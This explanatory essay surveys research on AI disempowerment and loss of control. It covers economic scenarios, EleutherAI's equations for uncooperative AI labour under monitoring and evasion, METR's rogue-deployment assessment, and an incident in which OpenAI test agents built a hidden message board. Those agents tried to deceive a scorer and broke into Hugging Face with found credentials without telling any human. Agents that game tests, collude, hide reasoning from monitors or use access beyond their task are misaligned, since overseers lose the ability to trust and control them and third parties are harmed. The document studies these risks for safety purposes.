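| AI companies' profits | 40 billion | 1,400 billion |
| Other income | 80 billion | 120 billion |
| Tax revenue | 100 billion | 400 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 70% | 5% |
| Share of revenue from AI profits | 10% | 87.5% |
| Grant per adult | None | 25,000 |
| Average adult's wage and grant, after tax | 21,000 | 31,000 |

The average adult's income has risen by almost half, but workers have lost influence relative to AI companies, a change called relative disempowerment. If half of all workers strike for a month, the state loses one twenty-fourth of a year's wage taxes, which used to be 2.9% of its revenue and is now 0.2%. Suppose the largest AI company earns 40% of the industry's profits throughout. It used to pay 4% of the state's revenue and now pays 35%, so its threat to move abroad puts far more pressure on the state than any strike.

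The AI companies then demand a tax cut, and the government halves the grant to pay for it. The average adult now has 18,500 a year, less than at the start. If data centres have pushed up the price of land and electricity until basic necessities cost 20,000 a year, the average adult can't afford them. The loss has become absolute, even though the country is four times as rich as it was.

The arithmetic doesn't require the government to halve the grant. Citizens can still vote, and a party that promised to protect the grant would probably do well. The example therefore depends on whether votes still influence the government when citizens have no economic leverage. Norway is a reason for some optimism, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

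The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, defends the overall argument but doubts that taxes matter much. He thinks it matters more that rulers need people alive to do the work, and that people can rebel if treated badly enough. If he is right, the change in revenue alone is less dangerous than automating both work and the army.

### How losses spread from one area to another

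A state can correct a market by regulating it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution's influence on another can do harm just as easily. Tobacco companies, for example, spent money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company could do the same to weaken rules that protect human jobs, and the extra profit would pay for more lobbying.

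The tobacco case also shows that harm can be corrected, since many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking indoors. This took a long time and relied on doctors, voters and courts that the industry did not control. The example supports the claim that harm can spread, but not that it becomes permanent.

Attempts to protect human influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If the state makes up for lost wages with a grant, people depend on the state for their income, and it gains power over them. If it regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI, it gains influence over what voters believe. Giving voters more power over the state makes the state more exposed to whatever has shaped their opinions.

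Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. A country that gave up some economic growth to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind, and the most powerful economies might then be the ones whose people had the least say. They conclude that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

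### Smaller harms that add up to collapse

The institutions in this account may work very well without people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different danger, in which institutions break down. It contrasts "decisive" risk, where a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, where many smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

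In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political constraints and corporate resistance have prevented an adequate basic income. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack household devices to attack infrastructure, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Society survives each of these problems, though all of them are serious.

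Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause a financial crash, which leads to riots. After years of fakes, people don't trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. No AI system or person is in control at the end.

Modest harms to several safeguards can combine to make a much larger risk. Suppose a society has three safeguards, such as backup power, trusted news and a solvent government, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing in a crisis. All three would fail in 1 out of 1,000 crises. If AI made each of them three times as likely to fail, all three would fail in 27 out of 1,000. Real safeguards also depend on one another, so the true increase could be larger.

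Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but it gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be irreversible, because most economies recovered within a few years.

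She also accepts that the harms would be hard to track, and argues that this is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She does not say how much damage would cause a society to collapse, and without such a threshold it will be difficult to tell a society near collapse from one that merely has many problems.

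### Whether everyone would lose power

Many critics agree that most people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique that its author describes as very rough, argues that some people will still own companies, land and computing power even if nobody earns a wage. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems are paid, companies can make so many copies of them that their wages fall to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. Either way, wealth would stay with humans, though concentrated among a few.

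The critique applies the same reasoning to politics. A few dozen people run the most powerful governments and AI companies. If their AI systems are honest, they can ask them whether their current course will leave them powerless, and they have strong reason to change it if so. If the systems lie, the problem is misaligned AI, a more familiar threat. The critique's rough guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

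Mowshowitz disputes the assumption that owners will stay in charge of what they own. He argues that an owner who wants to make as much money as possible will do best by giving an AI system that goal and leaving it alone. Asking for permission takes time, so owners who insist on approving decisions will lose to those who don't.

Other defenders of the argument imagine two teams of humans and AI systems that compete for a week, after which only the more powerful team survives. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other adds the condition that its humans must stay in charge. They expect the first team to win and its humans to lose control.

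The thought experiment assumes that the condition puts those who follow it at a disadvantage, and that a small lead after a week is enough to eliminate a rival. Most competition is less severe. Shareholders today leave nearly all decisions to managers and still receive the profits, and they can replace the managers if the profits stop. Mowshowitz needs to explain why owners of AI systems would lose the power to replace those systems as well as control over daily decisions.

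People at the top of a large organisation may often have less freedom than they seem to. The British king, for example, has almost no say in how the government spends the taxes collected in his name. But the crown gave up its powers only after a civil war, an execution and a revolution, so most people would not call a similar transfer of power from today's leaders to AI systems gradual.

For someone without capital or high office, it may make little difference whether power ends up with AI systems or with a small elite. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues describe a distinct way for power to reach a small elite. A small group could seize power on purpose, but it could also gain power because markets stopped rewarding everyone else and nobody with influence objected.

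Another argument in the critique is that society can wait and respond to a slow problem as it develops, with better AI to help. This is reasonable if people keep the means to respond. In the invented country, the time to defend the grant was while a strike still cost the government 2.9% of its revenue, but incomes were about to rise then.

### Whether property and law would protect people

People who stop working don't normally lose their rights. Pensioners own homes and shares, and courts protect them from theft by stronger neighbours. If everyone held shares in the AI economy, they could live on the returns, and their own AI systems could invest for them.

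Income from property protects only people who own some, and most people's main asset is their ability to work. Someone who lives on that income and loses it may have nothing to fall back on, like a pensioner who loses a pension, whereas a worker who loses their savings can earn more. Property rights also have to be enforced by the state. People who live on dividends instead of wages therefore rely more on courts and politicians, at a time when, according to Kulveit and colleagues, the state depends less on its citizens.

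Wealth can also lose its importance without anyone taking it. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who observes that English landowners were in a very strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's assets grow by 2% a year while the economy grows by 20%, after ten years the family is 22% richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by about four-fifths. The family can avoid this by investing in the fastest-growing companies, if it can identify them and they sell shares to the public.

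Property and law therefore protect people better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment, because even a small share of a vast economy could pay for a comfortable life. Formal models of bargaining may help determine how much people could secure without any economic or military leverage.

### Conflict and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička argues that people in these scenarios resist too little. He says Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and omit feedback that would slow the process. In his view, they treat technology as a force that drives society and neglect organised groups that might oppose it.

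Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door. People decide whether to walk through it based on what they believe is on the other side. A false rumour of failure can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. People might likewise react to the prospect of powerful AI long before it arrives. He calls a sudden social break caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

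His criticism is partly fair. Neither scenario contains a union that wins, a party that comes to power by promising to limit AI, or a country that takes a different path and prospers. But he overstates it when he says the feedback is exclusively reinforcing. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and society's slowly acquired resistance to harmful media, though they expect these forces to weaken.

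Resistance could also make matters worse. A government that fears unrest over lost jobs may buy more surveillance and automate its police sooner. Jedlička's example of a bank run itself involves reinforcing feedback, since each withdrawal gives other customers a reason to panic. His argument suggests that people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but it does not show that they would win the conflicts that might occur instead.

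### Labour's share of income

If AI is replacing workers, labour's share of national income should fall. Kulveit and colleagues list this share among the measures worth tracking, and report that in the United States it has stayed around 60% for over a century. Its level and trend depend on how it is calculated. Some methods count only what employers pay their employees, while others add an estimate for the self-employed, whose income is part wage and part profit.

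Labour's share of income can also fall for reasons other than AI replacing workers. Several US measures began to decline around 2000, long before companies used chatbots. Economists have blamed import competition, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies with high profit margins. Heavy spending on data centres could also lower the share by raising chip makers' profits before the chips replace any workers. A low figure in a particular year is therefore weak evidence that AI has made people less necessary.

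Even if AI did cause a fall in wages' share of national income, that would be evidence only about the economic step of the argument, not about whether elections still worked. The fall would also have to be enormous to match the one in the invented country, where wages drop from 70% of national income to 5%. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including AI's share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

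### What people hand over in conversation

The best data on individuals come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. More than 95% of the main classifier's scores were within one level of human ratings on a four-level severity scale.

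Researchers have looked for three ways a conversation with an AI might disempower someone. It could distort the person's picture of reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could tell them that the forest is only scrubland, talk them out of caring about it, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

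Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was a severe potential to distort reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each had a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. In the summaries, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance, passed judgement on their partners and wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. At 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

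These figures measure potential, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users regretted messages that Claude had written, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of actual distortion in value judgements, but they could have detected it only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

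About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the rates rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Claude's behaviour, the kind of people who leave ratings, or users' willingness to discuss personal problems may have changed.

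The study covers one company's assistant and examines each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone loses influence over months or years. It has little bearing on the claims about jobs, taxes or the state, and is more relevant to an early stage of the process, in which people still do the work but let AI make some of the judgements. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less faithfully, the economy could drift away from what people want before many of them lose their jobs.

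The ratings also suggest that consumers might not always keep AI in check. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms more favourably than average, and did the same for conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They gave much lower ratings when they had acted against their own values, which they often regretted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that harmful products would lose influence because people would see who was doing well and copy them. Consumers can punish a harm they notice, but someone who has come to believe a false story has no obvious reason to complain about it.

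## When part of the AI workforce stops cooperating

Control over AI can degrade because some AI systems work against the people who oversee them, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen even if every system obeys. This matters most inside AI companies, where AI systems increasingly write the training data, tests and monitoring tools for the next generation. Uncooperative AI labour is work by AI systems that makes the future AI they help build harder to oversee or correct. While uncooperative systems are a small part of the AI workforce, the others can help people find and fix the problem. As the uncooperative share grows, people lose some of that help.

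EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of this contest in 2026. Its main author, David Johnston, hoped such a model could one day give early warning of a loss of control. In the model's central case, uncooperative labour grows from 5% of AI labour to about 25% and settles there, which would be a lasting form of partial control. This result depends on several numbers that nobody has measured, and the model is least reliable when the uncooperative share is large.

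### Who builds the next generation

The model divides the labour that goes into building AI into AI labour, *A*, and human labour, *H*, which it holds fixed. A share *q* of the AI labour is uncooperative, and the remaining 1 − *q* is cooperative. The model measures AI labour by its effect on progress, not by computing power. At parity, when *A* equals *H*, removing the AI systems would roughly halve the speed of development. The ratio of human to AI labour, *h* = *H*/*A*, halves each time AI labour doubles.

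EleutherAI classifies tasks rather than whole models. A task is uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it, so a model that misbehaves in one task out of 20 is 5% uncooperative. Strictly, the behaviour must also tend to reproduce itself in later systems, so an agent that cheats on a test would count only if its work also made its successors more likely to misbehave.

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will take over AI research, so the model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in months or years. Time is σ = ln(*A*/*A*₀), where *A* is the amount of AI labour and *A*₀ is the amount at the start. Each doubling of AI labour takes about 0.69 units of σ, whether it lasts three months or three years. A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore follow the same path at different speeds. This works only if everything in the model speeds up together. If people needed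 six months to understand a new kind of misbehaviour however fast AI grew, a fast takeoff would be more dangerous than the model implies.

### Leakage, self-propagation and correction

New uncooperative labour comes from two sources. People and cooperative AI systems produce some of it by accident, which is called leakage. For example, an honest coding agent might write a faulty test, and the next model might learn to pass it by cheating. Careless work can easily make a successor less cooperative but is unlikely to make it more so. Uncooperative AI produces the rest, which is called self-propagation, as when the cheating model writes tests that reward cheating in its successor.

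In slightly simpler notation than the original, the amount of new uncooperative labour before anyone corrects it is

*G* = *k*(1 − *q*) + *k*ₕ*h* + *rq*

Here *k* is the leakage rate of cooperative AI, *k*ₕ is the leakage rate of humans, and *r* is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. If *r* is 1, neither has an advantage. Correction removes a share *O* of *G*. Total new labour of every kind is

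*F* = (1 − *q*) + *h* + *rq* − δ*OG*

where δ is the fraction of the corrected labour that goes to waste. A filter that blocks a bad output wastes the work, while retraining can leave a company with an equally capable model that behaves better. The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new production:

*q*′ = γ[(1 − *O*)*G*/*F* − *q*]

The prime means the change per unit of σ, and γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones.

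Nobody can correct a problem before finding it, so the model also follows a race between monitoring and evasion. It tracks known problems that nobody has fixed yet (*b*), problems that someone has fixed (*s*), and everything that helps misbehaviour escape notice (*e*), all relative to the amount of AI labour:

*b*′ = *M*/*F* − ρ*b* − *b*

*s*′ = ρ*b* − *s*

*e*′ = *E*/*F* − *e*

The rate of fixing known problems is ρ. The last term in each line appears because growth in AI labour dilutes whatever people or AI systems have built up. The detected share of misbehaviour is *D* = (*b* + *s*)/(*b* + *s* + *e*), and the corrected share is *O* = *s*/(*b* + *s* + *e*). New monitoring *M* and new evasion *E* are

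*M* = *c*[(1 − *q*) + *h*/*v*]

*E* = *c*₀*F* + *acq*

where *c* is the productivity of monitoring work, *v* is how good AI is at that work compared with humans, and *a* is how much evasion a unit of uncooperative labour produces for each unit of monitoring from cooperative labour. The term *c*₀*F* covers difficulty that arises without any deceit. A thousand agents running a research programme are harder to check than one assistant answering questions, even if all of them are honest.

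A rise in *q* therefore adds directly to the next generation's uncooperative labour. It also lowers *O* by weakening monitoring and strengthening evasion.

### A simplified steady state

A stripped-down version, which is not part of EleutherAI's analysis, makes the balance easier to see. Suppose human labour is negligible (*h* = 0), neither side has an advantage in reproducing itself (*r* = 1), correction wastes no labour (δ = 0), and the corrected share *O* never changes. Total new labour *F* is then 1. The uncooperative share stops moving when it equals its share of new production:

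*q* = (1 − *O*)[*k*(1 − *q*) + *q*]

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (1 − *O*)*k* / (1 − (1 − *O*)(1 − *k*))

| Leakage *k* | *O* = 50% | *O* = 30% | *O* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 31% |
| 10% | 9% | 19% | 47% |

With leakage of 5%, reducing the corrected share from 30% to 10% triples the uncooperative share. Partial control in this version lasts only as long as correction continues. If nobody corrects anything, *q* eventually reaches 100% at any positive rate of leakage, because each generation adds new mistakes and keeps all the old ones.

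### Where the numbers come from

EleutherAI bases its estimate of AI misbehaviour on rates that companies already report. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning and found deception rates from about 4.8% for an older model to 1.6% for a newer one. Google DeepMind found that its Gemini models committed sabotage in about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in only fractions of a percent of more natural ones. From these figures, EleutherAI takes 2.5% as the observed rate. It assumes that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, which would make the true rate 5%.

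| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share *q* at the start | 5% | Observed rate of 2.5%, divided by *D* |
| Detected share *D* at the start | 50% | Tests in which monitors caught 30–90% of agents with hidden tasks; cybersecurity data |
| Human labour *h* at the start | 5 | Estimate that AI speeds up developers by about 20% |
| Leakage *k* and *k*ₕ | 0.062 | The value that reproduces today's 5% |
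| Self-propagation *r* | 1 | Assumption of no advantage |
| Fix rate ρ | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour halves about every four months in Anthropic's audits |
| Evasion advantage *a* | 2 | Judgement that hiding gets more effort than looking |
| AI's skill at monitoring *v* | 1 | Assumption of parity with humans |
| Monitoring productivity *c* | About 1 | Assumption that people now document problems as fast as they fix them |
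| Passive difficulty *c*₀ | About 1 | The value that keeps *D* near 50% if nearly all AI cooperates |
| Wasted share δ | 0.7 | Rule of thumb about filters and retraining |
| Replacement rate γ | 1.75 | One major model release about every six months |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Growth in revenue, computing power and efficiency |

The fix rate has the best evidence, because five of Anthropic's model cards (the documents that companies publish with new models) tracked the same kinds of misbehaviour across several models. Most other values are guesses or follow from guesses. EleutherAI calculated leakage from the other values by assuming that today's 5% is roughly stable. If today's monitors catch less than half of all misbehaviour, the true starting share and the leakage rate are both higher.

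### What the full model predicts

In the central case, AI labour reaches parity with human labour after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. EleutherAI uses 10% as its high-risk threshold but acknowledges that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. The share then rises slowly towards 25%, passing 20% more than five years after parity.

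The share rises even though leakage stays the same. At the starting values, leakage supplies about 88% of new uncooperative labour, because people do most of the work and uncooperative AI has little influence on its successors. As AI replaces people, self-propagation supplies more of it. At the 25% plateau, leakage supplies only about 16%, and the corrected share has fallen from 28% to about 19%.

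Several single changes would keep the share below 10% in the long run:

- leakage from AI at half the estimated rate
- uncooperative labour that reproduces itself 30% less effectively than cooperative labour
- monitoring that is three times as effective, through luck or extra effort
- known problems fixed six times as fast

Even instant fixes would leave the share at about 8%, because monitors would still miss many problems. A lower starting share or more careful human developers would not help in the long run, because the AI systems' own leakage and self-propagation would soon outweigh both.

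EleutherAI also ran the model many times with random values for seven uncertain quantities. The share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. That figure depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose, which include a small group of runs with very high leakage, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances. The timing varied widely among the runs that ended above 20%. A quarter of them crossed 20% within five months of parity, and another quarter took more than three years.

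Observed misbehaviour gave some warning of which way a run would go. If it was no higher at parity than today, the chance of staying below 10% rose from 35% to 60%, and if it was higher, the chance fell to 29%. Uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding, so a sudden rise usually shows before they can conceal it. But for every good path there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely, so a company with a clean record could still be on a bad path.

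### Auditing old models with new tools

The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in an old AI system than earlier audits did, because monitoring improves while the system stays the same. EleutherAI found support for this in Anthropic's model cards, which report scores from successive versions of an auditing tool called Petri. When the same AI system appears in several cards, its score for misaligned behaviour tends to be higher in later ones.

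If the scores for an old model eventually level off, they also show how much the first audit missed. For example, if successive audits flag 2.5%, 3.8%, 4.6% and 4.9% of a model's tasks, and later ones stay near 5%, the first audit probably caught about half of the misbehaviour. Companies could then estimate *q* and *D* for that period instead of guessing, though only in hindsight. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends that companies archive old models, audit tools and records of how they used AI in development, so that auditors can repeat such tests.

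The model cards provide modest support. Petri gives scores from 1 to 10 rather than rates of misbehaviour, and EleutherAI had to read them from bar charts. Anthropic also changed the AI judges between cards, and a stricter judge would raise the scores even if it found nothing new. The model does not account for false alarms. If an AI misbehaves in 5% of tasks, an audit that flags 3.5% of tasks might be catching 70% of the misbehaviour, or it might be catching only 50% and wrongly flagging about 1% of the other tasks. People would need to check a sample of the flagged tasks to tell which.

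### Whether the plateau would hold

EleutherAI trusts its model least in the range where the central result lies. The equations assume that cooperative labour is much larger than uncooperative labour. If a quarter of the AI workforce were uncooperative, that quarter might sabotage or capture the rest instead of just hiding from it, and the cooperative systems might run out of capacity to correct so much misbehaviour. On the other hand, the model also leaves out the possibility that people who saw the problem might slow down and put far more effort into safety. The uncooperative share's rise past 10% is therefore a more meaningful result than the level at which it settles.

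Even within the model, the share is only weakly stable at 25%. With the central values, an uncooperative share of 50% would capture about 49% of new production, so it would drift back very slowly. If *r* rises by about 4%, to 1.04, the same share captures slightly more than 50%, and uncooperative labour eventually takes over completely. The forecast of lasting partial control therefore requires *r* to be very close to 1 or lower, but EleutherAI's own range is 0.85 to 1.35.

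Random variation adds to the danger. A new way for misbehaviour to spread might work for only a few months, but in that time the share of misbehaving AIs could rise too far for people to bring it back down. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation vary moderately over time, the proportion of runs in which this share stayed below 10% fell from 35% to 25–29%, depending on how extreme the variation was.

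The model also treats leakage as constant, but it could rise or fall. It could rise if more capable systems receive broader goals, such as increasing a company's market share, which conflict more often with honesty and caution. In *AI 2027*, misalignment appears almost at once in a new generation. EleutherAI represents that case with leakage of 0.9 and finds that monitoring and fixing would both have to become 30 times as productive to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%. Leakage could fall if AI systems turn out to be more careful developers than people.

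EleutherAI also makes its forecast more pessimistic by assuming that all of today's misbehaviour is self-propagating, although it accepts that very little of it is. A chatbot that lies to a customer, for example, does not usually make its successor more likely to lie. EleutherAI expects more misbehaviour to propagate itself as AI does more of the work, and counting all of it now is a crude way to allow for that. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%.

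Given these uncertainties, Johnston puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions and sees more value in learning which quantities matter and how to measure them. The policy conclusion that depends least on the exact numbers is that companies and governments should be able to respond quickly when observed misbehaviour rises. EleutherAI's suggestion of roughly tripling safety investment is weaker because it comes directly from the central case.

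### Whether selection favours uncooperative AI

The assumption that *r* equals 1 conflicts with an older argument. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems that disregard human interests will tend to spread more successfully than others, even if they don't want to spread. Natural selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions because companies adapt them for different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. An AI system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so the second will generally do better and win more customers. A system that is harder to switch off will also last longer.

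Only part of this argument is about *r*. A system that survives by hiding from auditors or resisting shutdown benefits from a low corrected share, which EleutherAI already counts separately. The lawbreaking system is a better example of a high *r* because it could earn more and pay for more copies even if nobody tried to correct either system.

EleutherAI gives two reasons for its neutral assumption. The first is that new training methods inherit most of their features from old ones, so good and bad behaviour may persist equally well. The second is the strategy-stealing assumption, that one side can copy whatever strategy works for the other. The second reason is doubtful here, because a cooperative system that copied a strategy of breaking the law would no longer be cooperative.

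People may prevent this kind of selection by choosing which systems to copy. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to breeding domestic animals, in which people select for traits such as obedience. Developers also redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from competitors, so AI does not evolve through small random changes as wild animals do. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

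The comparison with breeding fits the start of EleutherAI's model, when human labour is five times AI labour. By the time the uncooperative share passes 10%, AI labour is ten times human labour, and AI systems are doing most of the breeding. Human breeders can make mistakes too. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for.

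*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows how such mistakes could favour deception. In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors while people decide how much computing power each one receives. A lineage succeeds in the long run if its descendants keep designing successful descendants, regardless of how well its first member did. If deceiving evaluators gets a system more computing power than its ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests, which are harder to fool than human judges. That would be difficult for qualities such as honesty, which have no simple test.

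Some experimental evidence counts against a neutral assumption. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), researchers had language-model agents compete for bids and revise their strategies after each round. The agents drifted towards deception even though honest strategies could still succeed. Deceptive strategies also worked on new tasks, where honest ones often failed. But the agents were competing to win bids, not to train their successors, so the experiment gives no value for *r*.

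Selection could also favour cooperation if AI systems still needed people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a family of AI systems that sometimes all fail together, after which people choose which ones to restore. Helping people uses resources that a system could have used to make copies, but it improves the system's chance of being restored after the next failure. Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations, helping takes a tenth of a system's resources, and people offer no other reward. If people judge which systems have helped them with 95% accuracy, selection favours helpful behaviour about 15% of the time. It favours no helpful behaviour if their accuracy falls below about 86%, or if AI systems' capacity to restore themselves reaches just over 13% of people's. People can get much more cooperation by also rewarding helpful systems in normal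 times, and selection favours full cooperation if the extra reward makes up for the resources used in helping.

Lo and Zhao also cast doubt on one of EleutherAI's remedies. In EleutherAI's model, people can fix problems six times as fast without giving AI systems any new reason to hide them. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge behaviour imperfectly, strong penalties can make appearing cooperative more advantageous than cooperating. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their reasoning, and the models learned to conceal it. If correction has this effect, *a* rises with ρ, and faster correction helps less.

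## Unauthorised AI agents that humans can still contain

Control over AI systems can lapse suddenly, as well as through the slow change in behaviour across a company that EleutherAI's model covers. A group of agents can start doing something nobody asked for and continue until someone notices. A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In 2026, outside investigators assessed whether agents could start a rogue deployment inside an AI company, then studied what about 1,200 agents did during one week in July. In the known cases, the agents eventually stopped, but the people affected sometimes didn't find out until months later.

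### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March.

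METR sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills a rogue deployment would need to survive.

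To judge agents' motives, METR collected incidents from companies' publications, private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection. An agent that openly uses a forbidden computer scores high only on overreach, while one that lies about having finished a job may score high only on deceptiveness. On hard tasks, agents routinely overreached or deceived to complete the work or appear to have completed it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

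Training helps to explain this pattern. 80,000 Hours' discussion of the findings, *Landmark new METR report*, points out that companies reward models for convincing people that they have solved a problem, which can differ from solving it. An agent could therefore seek more computing power or wider access simply to get through a difficult assignment.

The evidence on whether AI agents could avoid detection was mixed. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so people could monitor their reasoning. Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the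 researcher's notes and brainstorming. This matters because an AI agent has to do the equivalent planning in its reasoning, which monitors may be able to read.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected both limits to weaken within months.

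This reassurance applies only once a company is looking for unauthorised agents. Participation was also voluntary. Any company could have left without the public knowing, and all four could remove private information about themselves. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

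### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

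In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, supposedly isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

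Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages for the others in software they shared. More than 50 agents joined this message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not submit these answers because they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this scorer, but OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

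The agents became interested in Hugging Face through this project because they hoped to find information there about how the scorer worked. One agent found working credentials on 10 July and got into a Hugging Face server early the next morning. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing to help, and about 700 eventually took part. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents, with many having several reasons.

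Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another went on using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the other agent obeyed.

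No agent told a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. A few raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead.

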